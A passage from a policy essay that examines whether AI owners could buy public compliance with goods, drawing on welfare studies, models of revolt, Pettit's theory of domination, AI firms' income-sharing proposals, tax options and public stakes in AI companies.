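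Providing money or goods can even turn people against the provider. Avenancio Leon, Howard and Mullins (2026), in *Dissecting Racial Politicization*, studied the introduction of food stamps, which help poor Americans to buy groceries. Black voters reached by the programme became more likely to register and vote as Democrats, while white voters moved towards the Republicans. These effects lasted at least half a century. Avenancio Leon and colleagues argue that parties may gain by deliberately making a programme divisive. An AI owner's rivals could likewise try to make his gifts divisive.

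### From small payments to total dependence

All these payments were small compared with what AI owners would supply in the scenario this report considers. PANES cost 0.41% of Uruguay's output. Recipients usually had some other income, and most lived in countries with secret ballots, where they could vote against the government and keep the money. People who depended on one company for all their food might behave very differently, especially if the company could monitor what they said and stop their deliveries the same day, but no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test this.

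Votes are also a poor measure of compliance, since a recipient can vote for the opposition and still obey the state. The trials are good evidence that modest gifts seldom produce loyalty by themselves, but they provide almost no evidence about obedience under the threat of hunger. Mexico under the PRI and Venezuela's food boxes provide better evidence about that, although neither case has a comparison group.

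China comes closer to the case of a provider whom recipients cannot vote out. Its main welfare programme, Dibao, is supposed to raise poor households' incomes to a local minimum. In her 2020 book *Welfare for Autocrats*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan argues that officials also gave it to people they considered likely to cause trouble, such as former prisoners. In her account, the benefit helped officials watch these people by giving them a reason to visit regularly, ask about their lives and put pressure on them. This differs from Xu's study, in which surveillance partly replaced provision.

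In an earlier experiment, Pan and two colleagues sent online requests for help with Dibao to about 2,100 county governments. Roughly a third replied. Adding a threat to organise a protest, or to complain to higher officials, raised the chance of a reply by 8 to 10 percentage points. Chinese citizens had some bargaining power without a vote because county officials feared both disorder and their superiors. If an AI owner had no superiors, citizens could threaten only disorder.

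Pan also argues that the policy can backfire, because poor people who are refused Dibao see it go to troublemakers, conclude that the government is unfair or incompetent, and sometimes protest. It is harder to establish that the policy causes protest than that officials favoured troublemakers, because places that use welfare this way may have been less peaceful to begin with.

### Hunger and broken expectations

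Extreme want does not reliably cause revolt. During the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least two million people, many starved in the streets of Calcutta near well-stocked food shops. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the famine as a child, has noted that there was little violence. Starving people are weak, and many of the dead had come from distant villages and had no way to organise.

A 2015 article by the economist Marc Bellemare found that higher food prices led to more unrest, but greater price volatility did not. He compared world food prices with newspaper reports of food riots for each month from 1990 to 2011. Since unrest can itself raise prices, he used natural disasters to isolate price changes that unrest had not caused. This method assumes that disasters affect unrest only through food prices, which may not be quite true.

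The political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard studied 55 large cities in Africa and Asia between 1961 and 2010. High world food prices went with more urban unrest in democracies but not in dictatorships, so world food prices alone do not determine whether people protest. Dictators may have kept food cheap for city dwellers, or people may have been too frightened to protest.

A price rise makes people poorer and also breaks their expectations, and these studies cannot fully separate the two effects. The Egyptian and Polish riots are some evidence that broken expectations matter on their own, because they began within hours or days of an announcement, before the higher prices could have left anyone hungry. If broken expectations matter more than hunger, an AI owner would be safer providing a steady supply of plain food than a generous supply that sometimes shrank.

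### How long the anger lasts

People also get used to losses. Ova (2026) uses this to estimate how long a population stays ready to revolt. The estimate is part of *Crisis without Collapse*, a theory of why capitalism has survived many predictions of its collapse.

In the model, people judge their income against what they consider normal, and their idea of normal moves a fraction *g* of the way towards their actual income each year. A sudden, permanent fall in income opens a gap of size *D*. People who are already far below normal feel one more loss less keenly, so they become willing to take the risk of revolting if the gap is above some threshold *e*. As they adjust, the gap shrinks by the fraction *g* every year. The period in which they might revolt therefore lasts roughly

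(1/*g*) × ln(*D*/*e*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose *g* is 0.3 and the fall is eight times the threshold. Measured in thresholds, the gap goes from 8 to 5.6 after one year, then 3.9, 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9, so the danger passes during the sixth year. (The formula gives 6.9 years because it is an approximation, which works best when *g* is small.)

Ova takes the speed of adjustment from surveys of how happy people are after their incomes change. These suggest that half of the effect wears off in 1.4 to 3.1 years, which gives a period of about four to nine years for a fall of eight thresholds. The number eight is only an example, and the result depends heavily on it:

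| Size of the fall, in thresholds | Years if people adjust quickly | Years if they adjust slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| 32 | 7.0 | 15.5 |

Nobody has measured the threshold, so we can't yet use the formula to predict how long a real population would stay dangerous. Ova points out that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 came within about five years of a sharp shock, but admits that this is an illustration and not a test. A test would also have to count the shocks that no revolution followed. It is also unclear whether people become willing to accept a government at the same speed as they become happier.

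Ova claims that a slow decline never makes people ready to revolt if each year's fall is below the threshold, however far incomes fall in total. This does not follow from the model, because people are still adjusting to one fall when the next arrives. If income falls by half a threshold every year and *g* is 0.3, the gap is 0.5 thresholds after the first fall, 0.85 after the second and 1.1 after the third, so people are ready to revolt by the third year. To stay safe indefinitely, a ruler would have to keep each year's cut below *g* times the threshold, or 0.3 thresholds here. Gradual cuts are still safer than sudden ones, as Egypt's shrinking loaves suggest, but they have to be slower than Ova says.

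The same process helps to explain why people feel little gratitude for cheap food but great anger when it stops. Within a few years they consider a new payment normal, so they feel its removal as a loss. Ova uses a standard estimate that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains. An owner would have to keep increasing the payments to maintain people's gratitude, but not to maintain their fear of losing them.

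There must be a limit to what people can get used to. In the model, people adjust to going from one meal a day to none just as they adjust to moving from a large flat to a small one, but nobody adjusts to having no food.

### Whether angry people can act together

People willing to revolt may still not act if they think everyone else will stay at home. A full city square helps because each person can see how many others are angry, and knows that the others can see this too. Ova argues that personalised media remove this shared knowledge. People who see angry posts can't tell whether their neighbours see the same ones, so many may share a grievance without knowing it.

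The argument relies on a standard model in which a government falls if a large enough fraction of people join a revolt. Each person who joins loses *t*, and gains 1 if the revolt succeeds. If everybody knows the necessary fraction, and knows that everybody else knows it, there are two stable outcomes, since people will join if they expect others to and stay at home if they don't. If each person has only a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of the fraction, there is only one outcome. The revolt succeeds if the necessary fraction is below 1 − *t*, and fails otherwise.

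Ova's conclusion that personalised media keep people quiet unless a government is extremely weak holds only if joining a revolt is very costly (a high *t*). If *t* is 0.9, people can overthrow only a government that would fall to less than a tenth of them. If *t* is 0.5, the value in Ova's diagram, they overthrow any government that would fall to less than half of them, including some that might have survived if everyone had been well informed. In this model, private information protects strong governments and endangers weak ones. Automated policing would help rulers by making it more costly to join a revolt and by increasing the number of people needed to overthrow them.

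The evidence so far mostly suggests the opposite. Ova cites studies in which social media increased protest in Russia, and mobile phones did so in Africa during economic downturns. The reply is that these studies measured the effect of being connected at all, whereas the theory is about feeds that show each person something different. The distinction is fair, but Ova does not test the effect of such feeds and accepts that they could increase or reduce protest.

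Among the mass protests of 2019 to 2024 that Ova considers, governments fell only in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Ova counts both as cases where the government could not buy people off, for example because it had defaulted on its debts or foreign lenders had restricted its spending. In France, where the government could still pay, it answered the protests of 2018 and 2019 with about €10 billion and survived. Ova defined what counts as being unable to buy people off after these events, so they show only that the theory can fit them. Lebanon also met the conditions, but its regime survived. If the pattern is real, the owners of an automated economy would be harder to overthrow, because they would be unlikely to run out of money.

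### Persuasion in place of goods

Rulers might also change what people want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what an elite would do if AI made persuasion much cheaper. The elite needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift public opinion, but each further shift costs more than the last.

Suppose, for illustration, that getting its way is worth 4 to the elite, and that changing the minds of a fraction *x* of the public costs 100*x*<sup>2</sup>. If 65% of people oppose the elite's policy, the elite has to win over 15% of the public to reach an even split, which Kunievsky treats as enough. This costs 2.25, so it is worth doing. If 80% oppose the policy, winning over the necessary 30% costs 9, so the elite gives up. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, winning over 30% costs only 2.25, and the elite can get its way even when 80% of people start out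 opposed.

Kunievsky's main result is that the elite would keep the public divided, because it may want the opposite policy next year and reversing a 50–50 split costs much less than reversing a consensus. But a rival who takes power can also reverse an even split cheaply, so each side has some reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn. At the original prices, a rival could afford to shift at most 20% of the public, so support above 70% would be safe.

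Kunievsky's paper is theoretical and contains no data on how well AI persuades people. Its argument that an elite has reason to divide the public also depends on the elite possibly changing its mind about what it wants. AI owners who always wanted low taxes on AI would have much less reason to keep the public divided, and would need only half of it on their side.

Kunievsky assumes that majorities still decide policy. As long as they do, owners could use cheap persuasion as a substitute for providing goods. If they talked voters out of a basic income, for example, they would not have to pay for one. Persuasion would be much less useful against hunger, because changing how people vote would not feed them.

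## The terms on which goods are given

Ugandans who received a one-off grant kept the skills and tools they had paid for with it, regardless of what they later said about the ruling party, while Venezuelans who depended on food boxes had to stay on good terms with the people who distributed them to keep receiving them.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why this difference matters. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that you are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in your choices without having to consider your interests or opinions. He calls this domination. His usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is not free at all, because he needs his master's permission for everything and has to keep the master in a good mood. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, the slave would be free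 for as long as the kindness lasted.

Pettit does not count every interference as domination. A compulsory tax doesn't dominate people if they share control over the government that sets it, through elections, courts and protest. His rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. An AI owner who fed a million people well and never asked them for anything would still dominate them if he could stop whenever he liked and they had no other way to get food.

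In a 2007 article, Pettit used the theory to defend a right to a basic income, since people with a secure income can leave a bullying employer. The income has to be a right, though, or they will depend on whoever pays it instead.

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible, because enough other people could always band together to overpower you. Pettit's defenders can answer that strangers would first have to organise, whereas an owner who controls the deliveries can act immediately.

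A more practical objection is that most people may care more about their standard of living than about who could take it away. Millions of foreigners have moved to the Gulf states for better pay, although an employer there may have great power over them. Many had poor alternatives at home, and they could save their wages and leave rather than depend on an employer for life, but they did accept some domination in return for money.

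The terms matter even to people who care only about money. Suppose a company offers 100 a year, with a 5% chance each year that the payments stop for good, and a public scheme guarantees 50 a year. Over 50 years, the company's offer pays about 1,850 on average and the public scheme pays 2,500. If the chance of stopping is only 1% a year, the company's offer pays more, about 3,950 on average. The case for putting welfare first is therefore strong if the giver is reliable. With an AI firm, recipients would have to trust whoever controlled it decades from now, including unknown heirs and buyers.

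### Five arrangements

The same income could reach people in at least five ways:

| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | Can recipients vote on it? | Can they save or sell it? | Does it survive a change of rulers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from firms | The firm's controllers | No | They can save past gifts but not sell future ones | It may survive a new government but not a new chief executive |
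| Goods in kind | The supplier, and often whoever hands them out | Only if an elected government supplies them | Hardly | Only if the new rulers want it to |
| Cash from the state | The government or parliament | Yes, in a democracy | They can save the cash but not sell the right to it | Often, if many voters receive it |
| Dividends from a public fund | Lawmakers | Yes, in a democracy | They can save the dividends but not sell the fund | More often, if a constitution protects the fund |
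| Individual ownership of capital or computing power | The state, by taxing or seizing it, and sometimes the firm | They don't need to, unless the state threatens it | Yes, unless the law forbids sales | Usually, but not a revolution |

Goods in kind give people the least protection against threats. Most food spoils, so people can't build up much of a reserve, and a threat to stop deliveries becomes serious within days. A family given cash could save some of it, and with six months' savings could ignore the threat for that long. However, cash buys less when prices rise, while a food parcel still feeds the same number of people. If a few owners sold all the food, they could take back much of a cash payment by raising prices. Cash is therefore safest where sellers compete or the state limits their prices.

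Cash and ownership can produce identical incomes. Imagine 100 people whose only income comes from machines that earn 1,000 a year in total, and one of them owns all the machines. A 40% tax, shared equally among all 100, would leave the owner with 604 and everyone else with 4. If the state instead gave each person an equal share of 40% of the machines, the incomes would be the same.

The two schemes lead to different incomes when the tax rate or the machines' earnings change. If a new government cut the tax to 10%, the other 99 people would drop from 4 to 1. To do the same to people who owned shares, it would have to take their property, which courts and voters usually resist more than a tax cut. If the machines' earnings grew tenfold, income from the shares would also grow tenfold, while a fixed payment would stay at 4 until somebody raised it. Growiec and colleagues, who call the ownership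 scheme universal basic capital, expect owners in the tax scheme to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

But shares that people can sell may not stay with them. In 1992 Russia gave vouchers for shares in state companies to nearly all of its roughly 150 million people. Prices were rising fast and many people were poor, so a lot of them sold their vouchers cheaply or put them into funds that later failed. Company managers and a few financiers ended up with much of Russian industry. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate their shares, because otherwise the policy would stop reducing inequality.

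Banning people from selling their shares would take away some of the independence that ownership is supposed to give, because they couldn't sell them to pay for an operation or to start again in another country. One compromise would be to let people sell a year or two of income from a share but never the share itself.

A share also doesn't guarantee an income. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, and whoever controls a company can move its profits into another business that the public doesn't own. People who hold shares without votes, like those Anthropic's new investors bought, have little chance of stopping this.

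Computing power has a similar weakness, since people can use their portion only while the data centre's operator lets them. A portion set as a fixed amount would also lose value as chips became plentiful, but 1% of all computing power might become more valuable as AI did more of the world's work.

### What AI firms have offered

AI firms have published many ideas for sharing the gains from AI, but mostly as policies for governments to adopt. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) presents nine groups of ideas, from training grants to national funds that would own stakes in AI firms. They include taxes on computing power and on tokens, which Anthropic thinks deserve serious study even though they would reduce its profits. It adds that none of the ideas is a definitive recommendation and that not all of them represent its positions.

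In June 2026 the company published a more definite framework, with proposals for different levels of unemployment. At around 5%, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the government extend investment accounts to all working-age adults, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At around 10%, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance and making monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. It would also support rules that slowed job losses, provided they applied to every AI firm. For unemployment above any historical peak, it lists possible taxes, a basic income and public funds, but writes, "We are not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario." It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", without naming an amount.

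Anthropic is thus least specific about the situation in which people would depend most on the terms. The investment accounts it discusses would not help much by themselves. The US government already puts $1,000 into an account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If that grew by 7% a year, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18, and a 5% return on it would be $170 a year. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts grow too slowly to make up for permanent job losses in the near future.

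OpenAI published its own 13-page paper in April 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), it proposes taxes on automated labour, a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and trials of a 32-hour working week. The page introducing the paper, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI promised to pay only for research grants and fellowships, credits for using its models, and a workshop. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company has since awarded grants to 14 projects. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, regards the paper as advertising.

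Sam Altman has made more specific proposals. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, he suggested that large companies should give a fund shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. The fund would distribute these, along with money from a land tax, to all American adults. If nobody sold shares, the public would own half of each company after about 28 years. In a 2024 interview, he suggested giving everyone a slice of a future model's computing power, which they could use, sell or give away.

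His latest and much smaller idea is to give the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. The company was discussing this in July 2026 and hoped that other AI firms would do the same. A source in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks "very preliminary". Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part. Fortune (2026) described the scheme as a voluntary donation. In October the blogger Cameron (2026) criticised such a fund in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, still treating it as an idea under discussion.

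Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. He used the phrase with the British prime minister in 2023 and at a technology conference in 2024, where he said there would be no shortage of goods or services. He did not explain on either occasion who would pay for this income, so he was predicting it, not offering to provide it.

None of these proposals obliges a firm to pay the public anything. The Anthropic founders' pledges are revocable too. OpenAI once had a stronger commitment. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps on investors' returns was to go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company. The non-profit may do better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful. But if OpenAI became rich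 enough to dominate the economy, the non-profit would receive about a quarter of the additional profit instead of nearly all of it. State officials reviewed the change, but the people who might have benefited from the old terms had no contract to enforce.

### Who should write the settlement

In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), Andrew Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that AI firms are the wrong people to write a new social contract. He argues that the major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the Louisiana politician Huey Long was demanding something more radical. People who may lose their jobs to AI have not yet organised or decided what they want, so Hall compares the firms' plans to a "settlement offer from one party to a negotiation that has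 not yet begun".

He also expects the public to demand far more than the firms have offered once jobs start to disappear. People might want to ban AI from some industries, give workers a veto over automation, tax AI much more heavily or break up the firms. Voters would be furious at missing out while the economy grew and a small elite became extremely rich, unlike in an ordinary recession, when most people suffer together.

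Hall predicts that the real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. He reasons that each extra point of unemployment has recently reduced the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary and that the estimates come from times when unemployment rose as the economy weakened. The estimates also concern when a party is likely to lose an election, and voters may start to demand punitive laws at a different point.

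Some of those demands came sooner than Hall expected. In May 2026 he saw no radical programme on AI with much political support. The next month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take half of the largest AI companies, and in November voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them. Economy-wide figures still showed no large loss of work to AI. Hall could reply that people often oppose data centres because they don't want one nearby, and that Sanders's bill has not passed.

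The best reply to his main argument is that waiting may hurt the public, because people will lose bargaining power as firms and governments stop needing their work. A flawed proposal made now could serve people better than a fair negotiation later.

A policy can also be legitimate even if its author is unpopular. German workers accepted Bismarck's insurance and later helped to run it, although he had meant it to weaken the socialists. This only partly answers Hall, because Bismarck acted under pressure from an organised movement, which Hall thinks is missing today.

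Hall believes that good policies need years of drafting before a crisis. Similarly, an expert quoted in another Fortune article (2026) thought OpenAI's paper deserved to be taken seriously as a way to set the agenda, but she wanted the discussion to continue beyond the company that had started it.

Hall would rather the firms provided data on how AI affects jobs. He also suggests that they commit to sharing profits automatically if unemployment reaches a certain level. This would avoid paying for a disaster that might never happen, but unemployment is a risky trigger because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If the share of adults in the labour force fell from 62% to 55% while unemployment stayed at 5%, about 11% fewer people would have jobs and the payments would never start. Economists in a survey Hall cites expected something similar if AI advances rapidly, with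 unemployment reaching only 6% but participation falling much further. A trigger based on the number of people in work, or on the labour share, would be safer.

### Taxes when wages shrink

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have studied how governments could raise money as wages disappear. Their proposals, which Anthropic and Growiec et al. both describe, change as AI advances. While people still buy most of what the economy produces, they favour taxes on consumption, possibly including a tax on tokens sold to the public. If AI systems come to use up much of what the economy produces, governments would have to tax capital directly, for example by taxing chips.

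A constant consumption tax has the advantage that it does not discourage saving. Suppose you have 100 and can earn 5% on it. With a 25% tax on everything you buy, you can buy goods worth 80 today or 84 next year, so waiting still gets you 5% more. If the government instead took half of your return, waiting would get you only 2.5% more, and you would have less reason to save.

The disadvantage of a consumption tax is that owners who save nearly everything pay very little. An owner who earned 100 and spent 10 would pay 2.5 under a 25% consumption tax, compared with 25 under a 25% income tax. He could reinvest the rest in chips and data centres, so a consumption tax could pay for people's food and still let ownership become more concentrated. A tax on capital would slow this but might also reduce investment.

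Growiec and colleagues compare these taxes with other policies in an economy where AI can do all essential work and still obeys people:

| Policy | Equality of income | Equality of ownership | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Rises | Rises | People must not be able to sell their shares |
| Tax on capital or chips, paid out equally | Rises | Unchanged | Owners can move or hide capital |
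| Permits to build chips and robots, with the revenue paid out equally | Rises | Unchanged | The state has to watch what firms build |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Rises somewhat | Unchanged | Natural resources earn a small share of income |
| Consumption tax, paid out equally | Rises somewhat | Unchanged | It misses what owners reinvest |
| Tax on tokens, paid out equally | Unchanged in the long run | Unchanged | Software's share of income shrinks |

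The token tax does badly in their economic model because the income eventually goes to the owners of hardware, not software, though they agree that the tax could help in the short run. If a few firms could keep charging high prices for their AI models, the tax would raise more than the economic model predicts.

Growiec and colleagues take the idea of permits from a 2026 plan by Larsen and others, in which governments would limit the number of chips and robots, auction the right to build them and pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend". Permits are harder to avoid than most taxes because a company can shift its profits to a tax haven on paper, but it has to buy a permit before it can build a data centre. However, the government would depend on continued construction for its revenue, so it would be tempted to sell too many permits.

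### A public stake in AI firms

Sanders's bill would create much more public ownership than Altman has discussed. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes a single 50% tax that firms would pay in shares. Altman met him and said that he supported public ownership but not at that level, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026).

Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. That is about $2.70 a day, less than the $4.20 that a basic healthy diet costs in rich countries. At the same valuation and rate of payment, a 5% stake would pay each American $100 a year. These payments would become significant only if AI profits grew substantially. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would also pay for housing and other public needs, leaving less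 for dividends unless its income grew.

The bigger immediate difference is control. Sanders would take half the voting shares and give the public a direct role in what the companies do, while a 5% stake would carry little influence even if it came with votes. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) think critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits.

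But the government would cast the public's votes. A party that controlled the government could use them to demand surveillance or favour its own supporters, and half of the votes would give it far more power to do this than a procurement contract would. The public would be safer if an independent board held the votes, or if citizens could direct their own, though most people with a tiny share would probably not bother.

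### Competition policy

Competition policy could also reduce people's dependence on particular firms. Breaking up a dominant firm, or stopping it from buying its rivals, would give customers other suppliers to choose from and lower prices. A basic income would then buy more, but competition policy would not provide an income to people who had none.

Some kinds of regulation more directly limit the power to cut people off. An electricity company generally can't disconnect a household for its political views. Narechania and Sitaraman, who think parts of the AI industry resemble natural monopolies, recommend borrowing from utility law. Their proposals include requiring firms to serve customers on equal terms, separating businesses that would otherwise favour their own products, and offering a public alternative. If a cloud company had to accept every lawful customer, people could rely on its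 computing power much more safely.

This would make the company's power less arbitrary in Pettit's sense, even if it remained the only supplier. The customer would still need a regulator or court willing to act, and would need its decision before running out of food.

### Whether a government could enforce the terms

A public fund could make competition policy harder to carry out. Suppose breaking up an AI firm would reduce its yearly profit by $100 billion because its customers would pay lower prices. A government that taxed profits at 30% would lose $30 billion. If it also owned half of the firm, it would lose half of the remaining $70 billion, for a total loss of $65 billion. The customers' savings might make up for this, but the officials responsible for the budget would face a large shortfall.

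The same conflict applies to safety. Axios points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the state would have a reason to keep AI firms from ever failing. This may appeal to the firms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

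The conflict would be smaller if the fund owned a little of every large company, as Altman's 2021 plan would have allowed. Lower AI profits would then often mean higher profits for the fund's other companies, because they buy AI. Owning many companies would also help if one firm moved its profits out of reach. The disadvantage is that the public would own less of the AI firms, which would matter if those firms came to earn most of the economy's income.

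A government that already depended on taxes from a few AI firms would have trouble imposing any of these policies. The firms could threaten to stop building, and the government might be unable to pay pensions while it waited for them to give in. It could prepare by keeping a reserve worth several years of their payments, and by taxing land, energy and consumption as well. It would also need courts, tax officials and soldiers able to work without the firms' systems.

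The United States still raises most of its revenue from people's work, so it could pass a law on public ownership now without risking its ability to pay its bills. The government can already acquire large stakes in companies, as the Trump administration did when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

A small dividend that started soon might also be easier to defend than a large one promised for a future crisis. Lawmakers could quietly repeal the promise before anyone had been paid. Once people were receiving money every year, as Alaskans do from their oil fund, they would notice a cut and could vote against the politicians who made it. This protection would still depend on elections that the firms and the government could not ignore.

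Most countries have no large AI firm to own or tax in this way. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base firms' contributions to a public fund on their sales in each country, which would let Kenya or Portugal claim a share from an American company. This would work only while the company still wanted customers there.
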